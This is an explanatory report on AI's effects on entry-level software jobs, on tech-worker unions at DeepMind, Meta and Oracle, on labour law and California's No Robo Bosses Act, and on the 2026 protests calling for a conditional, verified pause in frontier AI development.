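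Lee Tucker, an economist at the US Census Bureau, found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records, which cover far more employers than ADP's data. The bureau compared the decline to the effect of finishing college during a large recession. Massenkoff and McCrory's study for Anthropic found no general rise in unemployment, but it found that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14 per cent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was barely statistically significant.

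Software vacancies had begun to recover by late 2026. US listings were up 15 per cent, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), but senior and AI-related jobs led the increase. Such a recovery can help experienced engineers who were laid off without helping new graduates.

### The fall in computing enrolment

In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4 per cent at four-year colleges, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 per cent, so students were choosing other subjects. Enrolment in health courses at four-year colleges grew by 6.2 per cent. These figures are preliminary, and the centre will publish final ones in January.

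These numbers reflect what students expect, so they aren't independent evidence about AI. Students who read that programmers can't find work will avoid the subject whether the cause is interest rates or coding agents. Visa rules may also have put off international students, who have enrolled in computing courses in large numbers.

Fewer people are specialising in computer science, but students of other subjects are taking it up alongside their own, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026). These students may be well placed for jobs like Zemke's first, which required someone who could explain AI to civil engineers.

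Lower enrolment will reduce competition for junior jobs, but slowly. Most students who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030. Until then, the larger classes that started before enrolment fell will continue to enter the job market.

### Where future senior engineers will come from

Companies that hire only experienced engineers depend on someone else having trained them. Tracy Camp, head of the Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments, has urged industry leaders to invest in beginners. If they don't change how they hire, she told the Associated Press, "they're not going to have mid-level career people in a few years". SignalFire expects a shortage of leaders in five to ten years.

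The argument rests on how engineers learn. Universities teach what people can write down, such as algorithms and programming languages. Engineers learn the rest at work, by breaking things, watching a colleague trace a fault through several systems, and finding out why a sensible design failed. The code that juniors wrote for routine tasks was worth little in itself, but it offset the cost of training them. An AI agent now writes that code more cheaply.

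Each company also has a reason to leave the training to its competitors. Suppose a company spends $100,000 more on each junior than the junior's work is worth, and half its juniors leave for a rival as soon as they become useful. Each trained engineer it keeps has then cost $200,000. Offering an experienced engineer a large signing bonus might be cheaper. If every company reasons this way, nobody trains juniors, and they all bid for the same ageing group of engineers.

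South Korea's large companies used to recruit new software engineers in annual groups, but the leading technology firms now hire experienced people as they need them instead, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). Advertised IT jobs fell by 43 per cent between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4 per cent of the advertisements were for beginners. The paper says it is hard to prove that AI caused this, but argues that the loss of training matters whatever the cause.

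#### Whether a shortage will happen

Employers can reply that they have plenty of experienced engineers for now. Years of layoffs have left many looking for work, like the people Wong described in the Los Angeles Times, and a 40-year-old engineer may have 25 years of work left. Any shortage would therefore appear gradually, and rising pay for mid-career engineers would give companies an early warning. But companies couldn't respond quickly, because a new graduate takes years to become a senior engineer.

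AI may also improve so much that companies won't need as many senior engineers. That would prevent a shortage, though it wouldn't help a 22-year-old who wants a career. Coding agents have improved so fast since 2025 that employers can't dismiss the possibility, but it is a poor reason to stop training people. A company that trains too few engineers may have nobody able to notice when its AI agents are wrong, which is worse than wasting some money by training too many.

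Anthropic is an example of the current preference for experience. Co-founder Jack Clark said it was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. The company's figures show that juniors fell from 27 to 9 per cent of the engineers it hires. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer juniors if the company is hiring more engineers overall. For example, if Anthropic went from hiring 100 engineers to hiring 300, it would have hired 27 juniors both times.

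#### Employers that still want juniors

Some companies plan to hire more entry-level workers instead of cutting back. In February 2026 IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software jobs. It had rewritten the job descriptions so that juniors would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers. This is the clearest case of a large technology company planning to raise junior hiring because of AI, but IBM hasn't shown how many people it hired.

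Two other examples are weaker. Fortune reported in June that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, was hiring thousands of graduates, and that the IT services company Cognizant planned to hire more than 20,000 in 2026. Without a figure for earlier years, Amazon's hiring could be an increase or a decrease. Most of Cognizant's employees work in India, so its plans may do little for a graduate in San José.

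Small firms may offer more openings. Burleigh (2026) reported that businesses with fewer than 50 employees were expected to hire about 974,000 recent graduates between April and September 2026. That total covers every kind of job, and software engineers were among the occupations whose share of graduate hiring had fallen most. But some of these employers do want programmers. A forestry company called Georgia Tech's computing college because it thought AI could help its business. The university has also begun giving students a month of training in the skills the telecoms company AT&T needs before they start internships there, and it plans to extend the scheme to other employers.

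*A proposal* suggests that companies avoid juniors partly because they no longer know how to choose them. The usual coding interview tests a skill that AI agents now have. The post recommends giving each candidate two AI models, one that plays a customer with a vague problem and one that writes code, and seeing whether the candidate works out what to build. This interview could identify beginners with good judgement, but a company would still have to pay for the years they spend learning the rest of the job.

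## Unions and the bargaining power of tech workers

Unlike new graduates, engineers with good jobs had bargaining power, and for decades most of them negotiated individually. If a company refused an engineer a pay rise, a competitor would often pay more, so a union seemed to offer them little.

Many engineers own shares in the company they work for. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) traces this custom to Hewlett-Packard, which began rewarding staff with stock in the late 1930s. Companies usually hand over the shares in stages over several years, and an engineer who leaves early forfeits the rest. Engineers therefore have a stake in the share price and a reason to avoid quarrelling with management.

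Only 3.7 per cent of US workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to a union, compared with about 10 per cent of other workers, according to government figures that Steinhorn quotes. Emily Mazo, who studies tech organising at Columbia University, told Tech Policy Press that the rate in the private tech sector was just under 6 per cent. The lower figure covers programmers in any industry, while Mazo's seems to cover everyone who works at private tech companies. The rate for the whole US private sector is also about 6 per cent. If Mazo is right, tech companies are about as unionised as other private employers, though their programmers are probably less unionised.

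The two largest US tech unions that Tech Policy Press lists are at employers outside the tech industry. The New York Times Tech Guild has more than 700 members, and about 2,100 tech workers at the University of California recently joined an existing union of university employees. The Alphabet Workers Union is about twice the size of the Guild, but the list leaves it out, presumably because it is a minority union.

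### From social causes to job security

Mazo divides recent tech organising into periods. From about 2014 to 2019, workers mostly protested about matters outside their own jobs, such as immigration policy, government contracts, and race and gender discrimination. Their best-known success was over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI analysed drone footage. After many employees opposed it, Google did not renew the contract in 2019. Palantir took it over, as Lovely points out in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, so the protest changed what Google did without depriving the Pentagon of the technology.

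Mazo says these protesters learned from how their employers treated them that they and their bosses had different goals, so from 2019 to 2022 they also tried to gain some control over their workplaces. In 2019 staff at the Pittsburgh office of HCL Technologies, a Google contractor, formed the first recognised majority union of software engineers in the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union followed in 2021. Progress was slow even where workers won a vote. The New York Times Tech Guild won its election in March 2022 but did not get a first contract until December 2024, after a strike of about a week.

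Job insecurity is driving the current period of organising. Mazo says tech workers feel much less secure than they did five or ten years ago, because of the layoffs since late 2022 and because AI companies' promises of automation have given employers a "permission structure" for cutting staff. Kaitlin Cort, who founded What We Will, told Tech Policy Press that most people who now approach the group want to unionise, which was not true before. Dan Freedman of the Alphabet Workers Union said conversations about organising at Google had doubled in a year. Cort and Freedman both recruit for the movement, and people who enquire don't always join.

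Tech workers also still organise over social causes. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* describes Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google who kept politics out of the office until the war in Gaza began in 2023. Carroll objected to Israel's use of Google's technology and joined the Tech Workers Coalition, a grassroots group that teaches tech workers how to organise.

### The DeepMind vote in Britain

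The union drive at Google DeepMind in London belongs partly to the earlier tradition, because its main aim is to limit what the company's AI is used for. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that armed forces would never use the lab's technology and that an independent ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence, according to Lovely. The board met once, in 2015. In early 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon put its AI to "any lawful use" in classified work, although more than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse such work.

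In early May, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that theirs would be the first union at any frontier AI lab. The vote covered only union members, so it doesn't show how many of the 1,000 or more people in the London offices wanted a union.

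The organisers want Google to promise again not to develop technology whose main purpose is to harm people. They also want an independent ethics body and the right for individual employees to refuse projects on moral grounds.

They gave management ten working days to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, or to accept mediated talks, Computer Weekly reported. On 19 May DeepMind refused recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service, which opened an extendable period of 20 working days. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

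That route can be slow, and it can fail. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at one Apple shop in Cambridge. More than a year later, the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the union was not entitled to recognition. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) covers an earlier case that the CWU and Unite brought about Google's British company.

At the start of December 2026, DeepMind's London staff had not yet held the deciding vote, though Steinhorn expected it soon. About 1,200 people will be eligible, and the union will win if more vote yes than no. The organisers hope more than half will vote. If exactly 600 people voted, 301 yes votes would be enough. British law used to also require support from at least 40 per cent of the whole workforce, which would have meant 480 yes votes.

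#### What a win would bring

Management argues that even a recognised union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday, not over which contracts or technologies staff work on. The company used similar terms in May, when its spokesperson said it had declined a request to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026).

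When the Central Arbitration Committee imposes union recognition, British law requires the employer to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but nothing else. An employer can agree to discuss more, but DeepMind has given no sign that it will. So even a clear victory in the ballot would not give researchers the right to refuse military work, and staff would have to win that right by putting pressure on the company.

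The organisers have considered a "research strike", in which staff would stop doing work likely to improve products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model, but continue with minor updates to avoid detection. A secret slowdown could hurt a lab that competes on the speed of its research, but staff would lack the legal protection that British workers get when they strike openly after a formal ballot.

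Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is looking to amend contract clauses that ban staff for life from disparaging the company, including clauses in existing contracts. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had taken part in the union drive, resigned because she believed DeepMind's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated killing. She then made public an employment contract containing the ban. Her disclosure probably did more than the union to prompt the company's move, but employees think it also made management more cautious about fighting the organisers.

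By December, the DeepMind staff had won talks and the prospect of a ballot, but not recognition or any of their demands about military AI.

### Meta's staff in Britain

The union drive at Meta began with one worker in London who felt they had to either quit or do something. The worker changed their name on the company's internal platforms to "Union Rep" and asked colleagues what they wanted to do. The worker told Tech Policy Press that most colleagues had accepted the risk of a layoff as fair in return for high pay, but changed their minds when Meta introduced monitoring and forced transfers and treated them with "absolute disrespect".

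The group joined United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), the CWU branch that the DeepMind staff also belong to. By mid-June it had hundreds of sign-ups and hoped for thousands.

The organiser believed that 500 members would be enough for recognition, which was probably too optimistic. Meta has about 5,000 staff in Britain, and a union has normally needed a tenth of the workforce as members to apply to the Central Arbitration Committee. Five hundred members would therefore let the union apply, but it would normally still have to show majority support.

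In September a different union, Prospect, signed an agreement with Meta that lets it speak to those 5,000 people. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Prospect reached a similar agreement in November with Google, which has more than 7,000 staff in Britain. Prospect can now hold recruitment sessions in Google's offices, including the one at King's Cross in London, and talk to staff online. It hopes to recruit enough members to seek recognition and a say in how Google introduces AI.

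The law probably contributed more to these agreements than staff pressure did. At the end of October, British unions gained a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit, and an employer that keeps refusing can be fined up to £500,000. Meta signed about a month earlier, when it could already see that it would soon have little choice.

Meta's British staff have therefore gained easier access to a union, though not to the one they first approached. UTAW had not announced recognition at Meta by December. If the two unions compete for the same members, each may take longer to reach the number it needs.

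### Oracle's laid-off workers

The former Oracle employees had the weakest position because they could no longer withhold their work. They were also scattered across several countries. Through Cort, they set up a Slack channel that grew to hundreds of people, and they wrote a letter asking for higher severance and longer healthcare cover. They said Oracle's terms were below the industry standard and claimed that the company had used them to train AI systems before dismissing them.

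More than 600 people signed the letter in April. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters, so the workers sent those as well, but nothing happened. Each request went through an online ticketing system, where an anonymous member of the personnel department answered without giving reasons. "You don't know who you're talking to", one organiser complained to Tech Policy Press.

Oracle insisted on individual letters, which turned a collective demand back into hundreds of separate requests that were each easy to refuse. A recognised union could have stopped this, because a US employer must negotiate with the union and can't bypass it to make separate deals with its members. The Oracle workers started organising only after losing their jobs, when it was too late to form a union. There are no reports that they had won anything from the company by December, but the Slack channel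 let them compare terms. Cort's group is now writing guides for tech workers who want to organise earlier.

### Who still has bargaining power

A worker's bargaining power depends on how much their departure would hurt the employer and how much losing the job would hurt them. For most of the industry's history, both factors favoured engineers. Layoffs and AI have since increased the bargaining power of some groups of workers and reduced that of others.

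Lovely argues that researchers at the AI labs are close to the height of their power. Training better models is among the most valuable work in the world, very few people can do it, and labs have offered some of them pay packages worth a billion dollars. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind has gone years without layoffs, and its personnel department worries about people leaving. Liguori argues that no lab could withstand a strike, because models such as Gemini and Claude need constant maintenance.

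But the researchers are also trying to build AI that can do AI research. If they succeed, a lab will be able to buy more computer chips instead of keeping its researchers happy, and the researchers will lose their bargaining power. Lovely concludes that they should use this power while they have it, and the DeepMind organisers give the same reason for unionising now. Waiting is risky because nobody knows how long the power will last.

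A difficulty with this argument is that people with great individual power can usually get what they want without a union, or accept money instead. In 2017, DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google because they worried about how it would use their inventions. Google raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

Victory at one lab might also change little. OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the start-up Reflection have accepted the same Pentagon terms as Google, so the military would have other suppliers, as it did after Project Maven. Lovely replies that staff at those companies have leverage too, and that one success would encourage them. He thinks researchers can influence whether their employer signs a military contract, but doesn't expect them to turn the company away from its main aim of automating human work.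 Lab staff who want AI development to slow down have so far relied mainly on open letters and public warnings rather than unions.

Those who think most tech workers have already lost their power point first to the job market. Freedman said Google engineers used to have several other jobs they could go to, and that without this cushion "everything feels so much more fragile". An engineer who expects to spend a year looking for work will think carefully before annoying a manager. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees who protested against its contract with the Israeli government. The employee letter opposing classified military work did not stop the Pentagon deal.

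JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, organisers who wrote *Against Tech Oligarchy*, a history of the tech workers' movement, see a deliberate effort to weaken workers. Smith (2026), in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, introduces an interview in which they discuss how tech bosses turned to "authoritarianism and austerity" to crush the movement. The dismissals at Google fit this description, but the large layoffs fit it less well because companies had strong financial reasons for them and also cut many people who had never protested. Still, a layoff can frighten the remaining staff even if the employer didn't intend it to.

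The two sides are mostly describing different groups of workers, and the evidence supports each side about its own group. A lab with 1,200 researchers it can't easily replace has agreed to talks, while 4,500 Google employees received no formal answer to their petition. But ordinary tech workers still have some power. Meta made concessions on its monitoring program within weeks of the May layoffs, even though its staff had good reason to be afraid, because it needed their cooperation to collect useful data.

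The lab staff's power is also less certain than Lovely suggests, because they have hardly tested it and no frontier lab has yet faced a strike. DeepMind's management may be polite to the organisers because talking requires little of it. Its reaction to a research strike would be much better evidence of the staff's power.

### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects workers who act together over pay and conditions, even if they have no union. In 1962, the Supreme Court upheld the reinstatement of seven workers whom a Baltimore company had dismissed for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop. They had no union and had made no formal demand before they left.

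A petition about severance or computer monitoring falls well within this protection, so neither Google nor Meta could lawfully dismiss an ordinary employee for signing one. A walkout over pay is riskier because the employer can't dismiss the strikers but can hire permanent replacements and make the strikers wait for vacancies. The act does not protect employees who stay at work but deliberately do only part of their job, so a research strike in California would leave its participants exposed to dismissal.

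The act protects a protest only if workers can show a connection to their own interests as employees, which is hard if they object to what a customer does with the product. An engineer who refuses to work on a Pentagon contract for moral reasons may therefore be unprotected. Even a majority union could not force a US employer to negotiate over whom it sells to, because the duty to bargain covers pay, hours and working conditions. American law is somewhat broader than British law here, but would leave the DeepMind staff with much the same problem.

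An engineer who joined the July march on the AI labs would have had to rely on a different law, California's ban on employers controlling their employees' political activities. That law gives some protection to employees who march outside working hours.

The 1935 act also leaves out many people in the industry:

- **Managers and supervisors.** Anyone who uses their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct other staff can fall into this group. A company can lay off an engineering manager like anyone else, but it can also dismiss one for signing a petition.
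- **Independent contractors.** Self-employed programmers have no rights under the act. People who work through an agency are its employees and do have rights, but the tech company can often end their assignment without giving a reason.
- **Public employees.** The University of California's tech workers organised under a separate state law.

The National Labor Relations Act protects foreign engineers on work visas, but it helps them less because a case over a dismissal can take years and their visas don't let them stay that long without a job. If the worker wins, the National Labor Relations Board can order the company to rehire them and pay their lost wages, but it generally can't impose a fine. A large company can easily afford to lose such a case, particularly if the dismissal discourages others from organising.

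Workers who want bargaining rights usually need signatures from 30 per cent of a suitable group of employees, and then a majority of votes in an election. The Alphabet Workers Union has signed up less than 1 per cent of Alphabet's workforce, so it is far from qualifying for a company-wide election. It could try to organise one team or office at a time, as the HCL workers did in Pittsburgh.

### California's law on automated firing

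Unions can also ask legislators for what they can't win from employers. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which limits how employers in California use AI to dismiss or discipline workers. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, objecting that it required notices even for harmless software.

California employers may no longer rely on an automated system alone for firing decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *California bans AI-only firing decisions with No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). If they rely mainly on one, a person must check its conclusion against other information, such as a manager's evaluation, colleagues' reviews or the personnel file. The employer must also give the worker written notice that AI was the main basis for the decision, a description of the data it used and the name of someone who can explain further.

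Suppose a company's software ranks an engineer in the bottom tenth of the department because of low activity on a code-sharing site. Under SB 947, a manager couldn't approve a dismissal based on the ranking alone. A reviewer would have to look further and might find that the engineer had spent that time training new colleagues. But the employer itself decides whether it relied "primarily" on the software, and a manager who already wants to dismiss someone can usually find a poor review to support the ranking.

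SB 947 would be relevant to a claim like the one in the Meta employees' lawsuit, that software scores determined whom the company laid off. It would not help an engineer whose manager decides, without consulting software, that AI agents can do the team's work. Most of the layoffs that tech workers protested in 2026 seem to have started with executives' decisions about budgets and AI, which the law would not regulate.

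In the same week, Newsom signed other workplace laws, including bans on using AI to predict workers' emotional states and on any AI surveillance in workplace toilets (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant that it was "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" because employers previously had no rules to follow on electronic monitoring, though she wanted much more.

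The package also requires companies to tell workers if AI caused their layoff, Bot Mutiny reported. These disclosures could produce better evidence about AI-washing if employers are more forthcoming than they have been on New York's layoff form.

Tech workers owe these laws largely to unions in other industries. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored the bills and declared victory when Newsom signed them. San José Spotlight (2026) reported that a San José coalition that campaigned for SB 947 included security guards and supermarket staff. One guard described an app and a car camera that track guards throughout their shifts, a complaint similar to that of Meta's engineers.

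Unions for some public employees in San José have sought more protection than the new laws provide. In contract talks, they have demanded a guarantee that the city will not use AI tools to reduce its workforce. The city had not agreed by September, but the unions' bargaining rights meant it had to discuss the demand, an obligation Google and Oracle did not have. Mazo wants to give tech workers a similar say without waiting for them to unionise, by requiring tech companies to reserve board seats for staff-elected representatives.

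## The march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 11 July 2026, supporters of Stop The AI Race marched through San Francisco to ask every major AI lab to promise to stop. A union bargains with one employer at a time, but the group wanted all the labs to commit because one that stopped on its own would fall behind its competitors.

### The route and the crowd

The marchers met outside OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay, with banners that read "AI is not inevitable" and "Pause AI". They crossed the Fourth Street drawbridge, passed the baseball stadium during a Giants game and stopped at Anthropic's headquarters. They then went to Google DeepMind's offices, according to *Photos*, Hunter's (2026) picture report for the local news site Mission Local. The organisers had planned speeches at all three offices and arranged a police escort.

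Two or three hundred people seems a fair estimate of the march's size. Hunter reported hundreds and Sloan the low hundreds, while other counts ran from just over 100 to about 400. The accounts all describe one event, since the date, starting point and route match. People join and leave a three-hour walk, and Sloan's account ends at Anthropic, so the crowd may well have been smaller by the last stop.

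Nobody recorded how many of the marchers worked at the labs. Ten days earlier, *You Should Come to The AI Protest* (Mehta, 2026) had urged lab employees to attend and tried to answer those who feared for their careers or thought they would look like hypocrites. Mehta argued that people who build the models are more believable than nurses or artists when they ask for a slowdown. Mehta also suggested that anyone afraid of being the only employee in the photographs could agree to go if ten colleagues went too.

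None of the three companies seems to have responded publicly to the march.

### The hunger strikes and the March protest

The campaign grew out of hunger strikes in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters, as Futurism reported, but failed to get the company to stop developing its models. Michaël Trazzi held a shorter hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London and ended it early for health reasons. The main demand there was that Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder, agree to a conditional pause.

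Trazzi then helped organise Stop The AI Race. On 21 March 2026 the group held its first San Francisco march, from Anthropic to OpenAI and on to xAI, Elon Musk's lab. Futurism put the crowd at nearly 200, including former tech workers, researchers and members of the campaign groups PauseAI and QuitGPT. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported only dozens at the start, outside Anthropic. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history.

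The organisers promised a bigger protest in July and replaced xAI with Google DeepMind as a target. The crowd was probably somewhat larger than in March, though the estimates are too rough to confirm it.

### What the marchers demanded

Stop The AI Race wants the chief executive of each major AI lab to commit publicly to a pause that would take effect only if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same".

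The demand sets no date or length for the pause, and it doesn't define a major lab or explain how anyone would check compliance. It also doesn't require any lab to stop anything today. Futurism described the March protesters as calling for a complete stop to AI development, which leaves out the demand's condition. PauseAI does want something closer to a complete stop. Its *Theory of Change* calls for a global halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control.

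Trazzi wants a pause because he thinks AI able to automate AI research could improve itself and might drive humanity to extinction. Some lab leaders take that danger seriously but keep building because they expect a less careful competitor to replace them if they stop. Roger Dearnaley illustrated this reasoning with hypothetical numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If a lab sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome when it leads and a 60 per cent chance when anyone else does, it would expect stopping alone to make disaster more likely. Such a lab could still want all labs to stop together.

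### How a conditional promise works

Suppose there are only two labs, and each scores every possible outcome. A joint pause is worth 3 to each lab and a race is worth 2, because both think the race is dangerous. If only one lab pauses, the other gets a commanding lead, worth 5, and the lab that paused gets 0.

| | B pauses | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| A keeps going | A 5, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

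With no promises, A does better by continuing whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B stops, 2 instead of 0 if B continues). The same is true of B. So both continue and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose A promises to pause if B does, and each lab can see what the other is training. If B keeps going, A does too and gets 2, the same as it would have without the promise. If B pauses, A pauses and gets 3. A therefore can't lose by making the promise. B can't gain by breaking a pause, because A would see it and resume training, and both would get 2 again.

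The promise fails if the labs can't see each other's work, because B can announce a pause, keep training in secret and get 5 while A gets nothing. A can foresee this, so it won't pause.

Real inspections would fall between these cases. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other lab to resume, so that both score 2. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p* on average, or 5 − 3*p*. That is less than the 3 points for honesty only if *p* is more than two-thirds. An honest pause therefore holds with a 90 per cent chance of detection, when cheating is worth 2.3, but not with a 50 per cent chance, when it is worth 3.5.

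If sole possession of the best AI were worth 20 points instead of 5, inspectors would have to catch about 94 per cent of cheats. They would also have to catch them quickly, since a lab that trains undetected for six months keeps most of its lead.

Verification is decisive only for labs that fear the race but still want to win it. A lab that expects a secretly built superintelligence to kill its makers too would score a solo lead far below 5, perhaps below 3, so it would have no reason to cheat. A lab that thinks it can build powerful AI safely may score a joint pause below a race. That lab gives something up by making the promise, because its competitors might one day meet the condition.

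Even if every lab promised to stop on the condition that the others did too, they could all keep going without breaking their word, so somebody would still have to propose a date. Trazzi plans to get the promises first. "Once we have everyone agreeing", he told Campbell, "I think we can enforce this".

### The objections

#### Chinese labs

Critics of a slowdown say it would let China catch up. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among the Silicon Valley figures who made this argument in September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly agrees. He wrote that American labs can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese labs, and later said this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

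The marchers' condition answers this objection in principle. It covers every major lab in the world, so no American lab would have to stop until the Chinese labs had credibly stopped. But it also gives each lab a veto. If there were eight major labs and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, there would be only a 43 per cent chance that all eight agreed. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China was thinking of stopping.

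Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would accept more risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government insisted on racing, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. This plan could break the deadlock over who goes first, but it would use up some of the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

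A slowdown can also last longer if China has fewer advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America has ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

#### Hidden training

A very large training run is difficult to hide because it needs many thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. Smaller experiments are much easier to hide, and they can produce methods that make the next large run more effective. A lab could therefore obey a ban on large runs for a year and still make substantial progress.

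The labs would also have to agree on which work to stop. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. Post-training then improves the model's skills and behaviour, and can make it much more capable. If a pause covered only pretraining, the labs could keep improving their existing models through post-training.

In a post that Sloan quotes, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that a pause would require developers to be able to verify that others around the world have stopped and that nobody can use a joint slowdown to get ahead in secret. It promised to do research towards such a system. The organisers can fairly reply that a lab doesn't need to wait for that system before promising to pause, because a promise that depends on credible proof doesn't bind anyone until the proof exists.

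#### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their trained models for anyone to download. Nobody can recall these open-weight models, and people could keep adapting them during a pause. The marchers weren't asking for a recall, but developers of the best open-weight models would presumably count as major labs and would have to stop training new models.

A long pause would become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and methods improve, because smaller companies could then train models that only the largest can afford now. Promises from a few chief executives might sustain a pause for some years, but after that governments would have to enforce it.

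#### Lost benefits

Amodei started out as a biologist and went into AI because he thought it would speed up the search for treatments. If he is right, a pause means some people will die of diseases that better models would have helped to cure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company's leaders also consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Sloan answers that businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb even the models they already have, a point Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark often makes. This reply works well for most commercial uses but is weaker for a medical problem that today's models can't solve. In that case, the argument for a pause has to rest on how likely disaster is without one.

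#### Whether a pause is possible at all

PauseAI says the belief that a pause is impossible is self-fulfilling, because people who hold it don't try to get one. It adds that a movement organised around a pause can support any serious safety policy. The table of payoffs partly supports the first argument. Two labs that each expect the other to race will both race, even if they could verify a pause and would both prefer one. But without verification, changing what people believe won't remove the reward for cheating.

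### What the labs had already said

The organisers argued that the three labs were already close to agreeing on a pause. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis had said he would be open to a conditional pause, according to Stop The AI Race. Amodei also said there that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. Other developers were competing too, so this committed Amodei to very little.

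The third example was OpenAI's 2018 charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. But OpenAI also promises to help that project finish, which is the opposite of a pause.

The Anthropic Institute came closest to meeting the demand. In a post, it wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were a reliable way to verify a pause and other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The marchers had set almost the same condition, but the post gave an expectation, not a commitment, and it did not come from the chief executive himself.

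On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress. Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it within nine hours. Musk had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but Berkowitz noted that he had not joined the industry's own earlier calls for a slowdown.

*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) summarised three steps that Amodei proposed. Labs would bring in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the calls for a slowdown were a bid to shape regulation in the companies'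 favour or an election-season trick.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its makers intend. Amodei said no security or safety incident had prompted the delay.

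Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. Amodei wants a law that initially sets the delay at 60 to 90 days.

He called a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates from its modelling that the delay will put off dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is probably small mainly because Anthropic's research continues, so the run can use whatever the staff have learned by the time it starts in January. Other labs will not have stopped at all.

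Amodei was measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its rivals, while Lifland was measuring how much time it gives everyone else. One lab can fall far behind by delaying alone and still give the world little extra time, which is why the marchers want all the labs to stop together.

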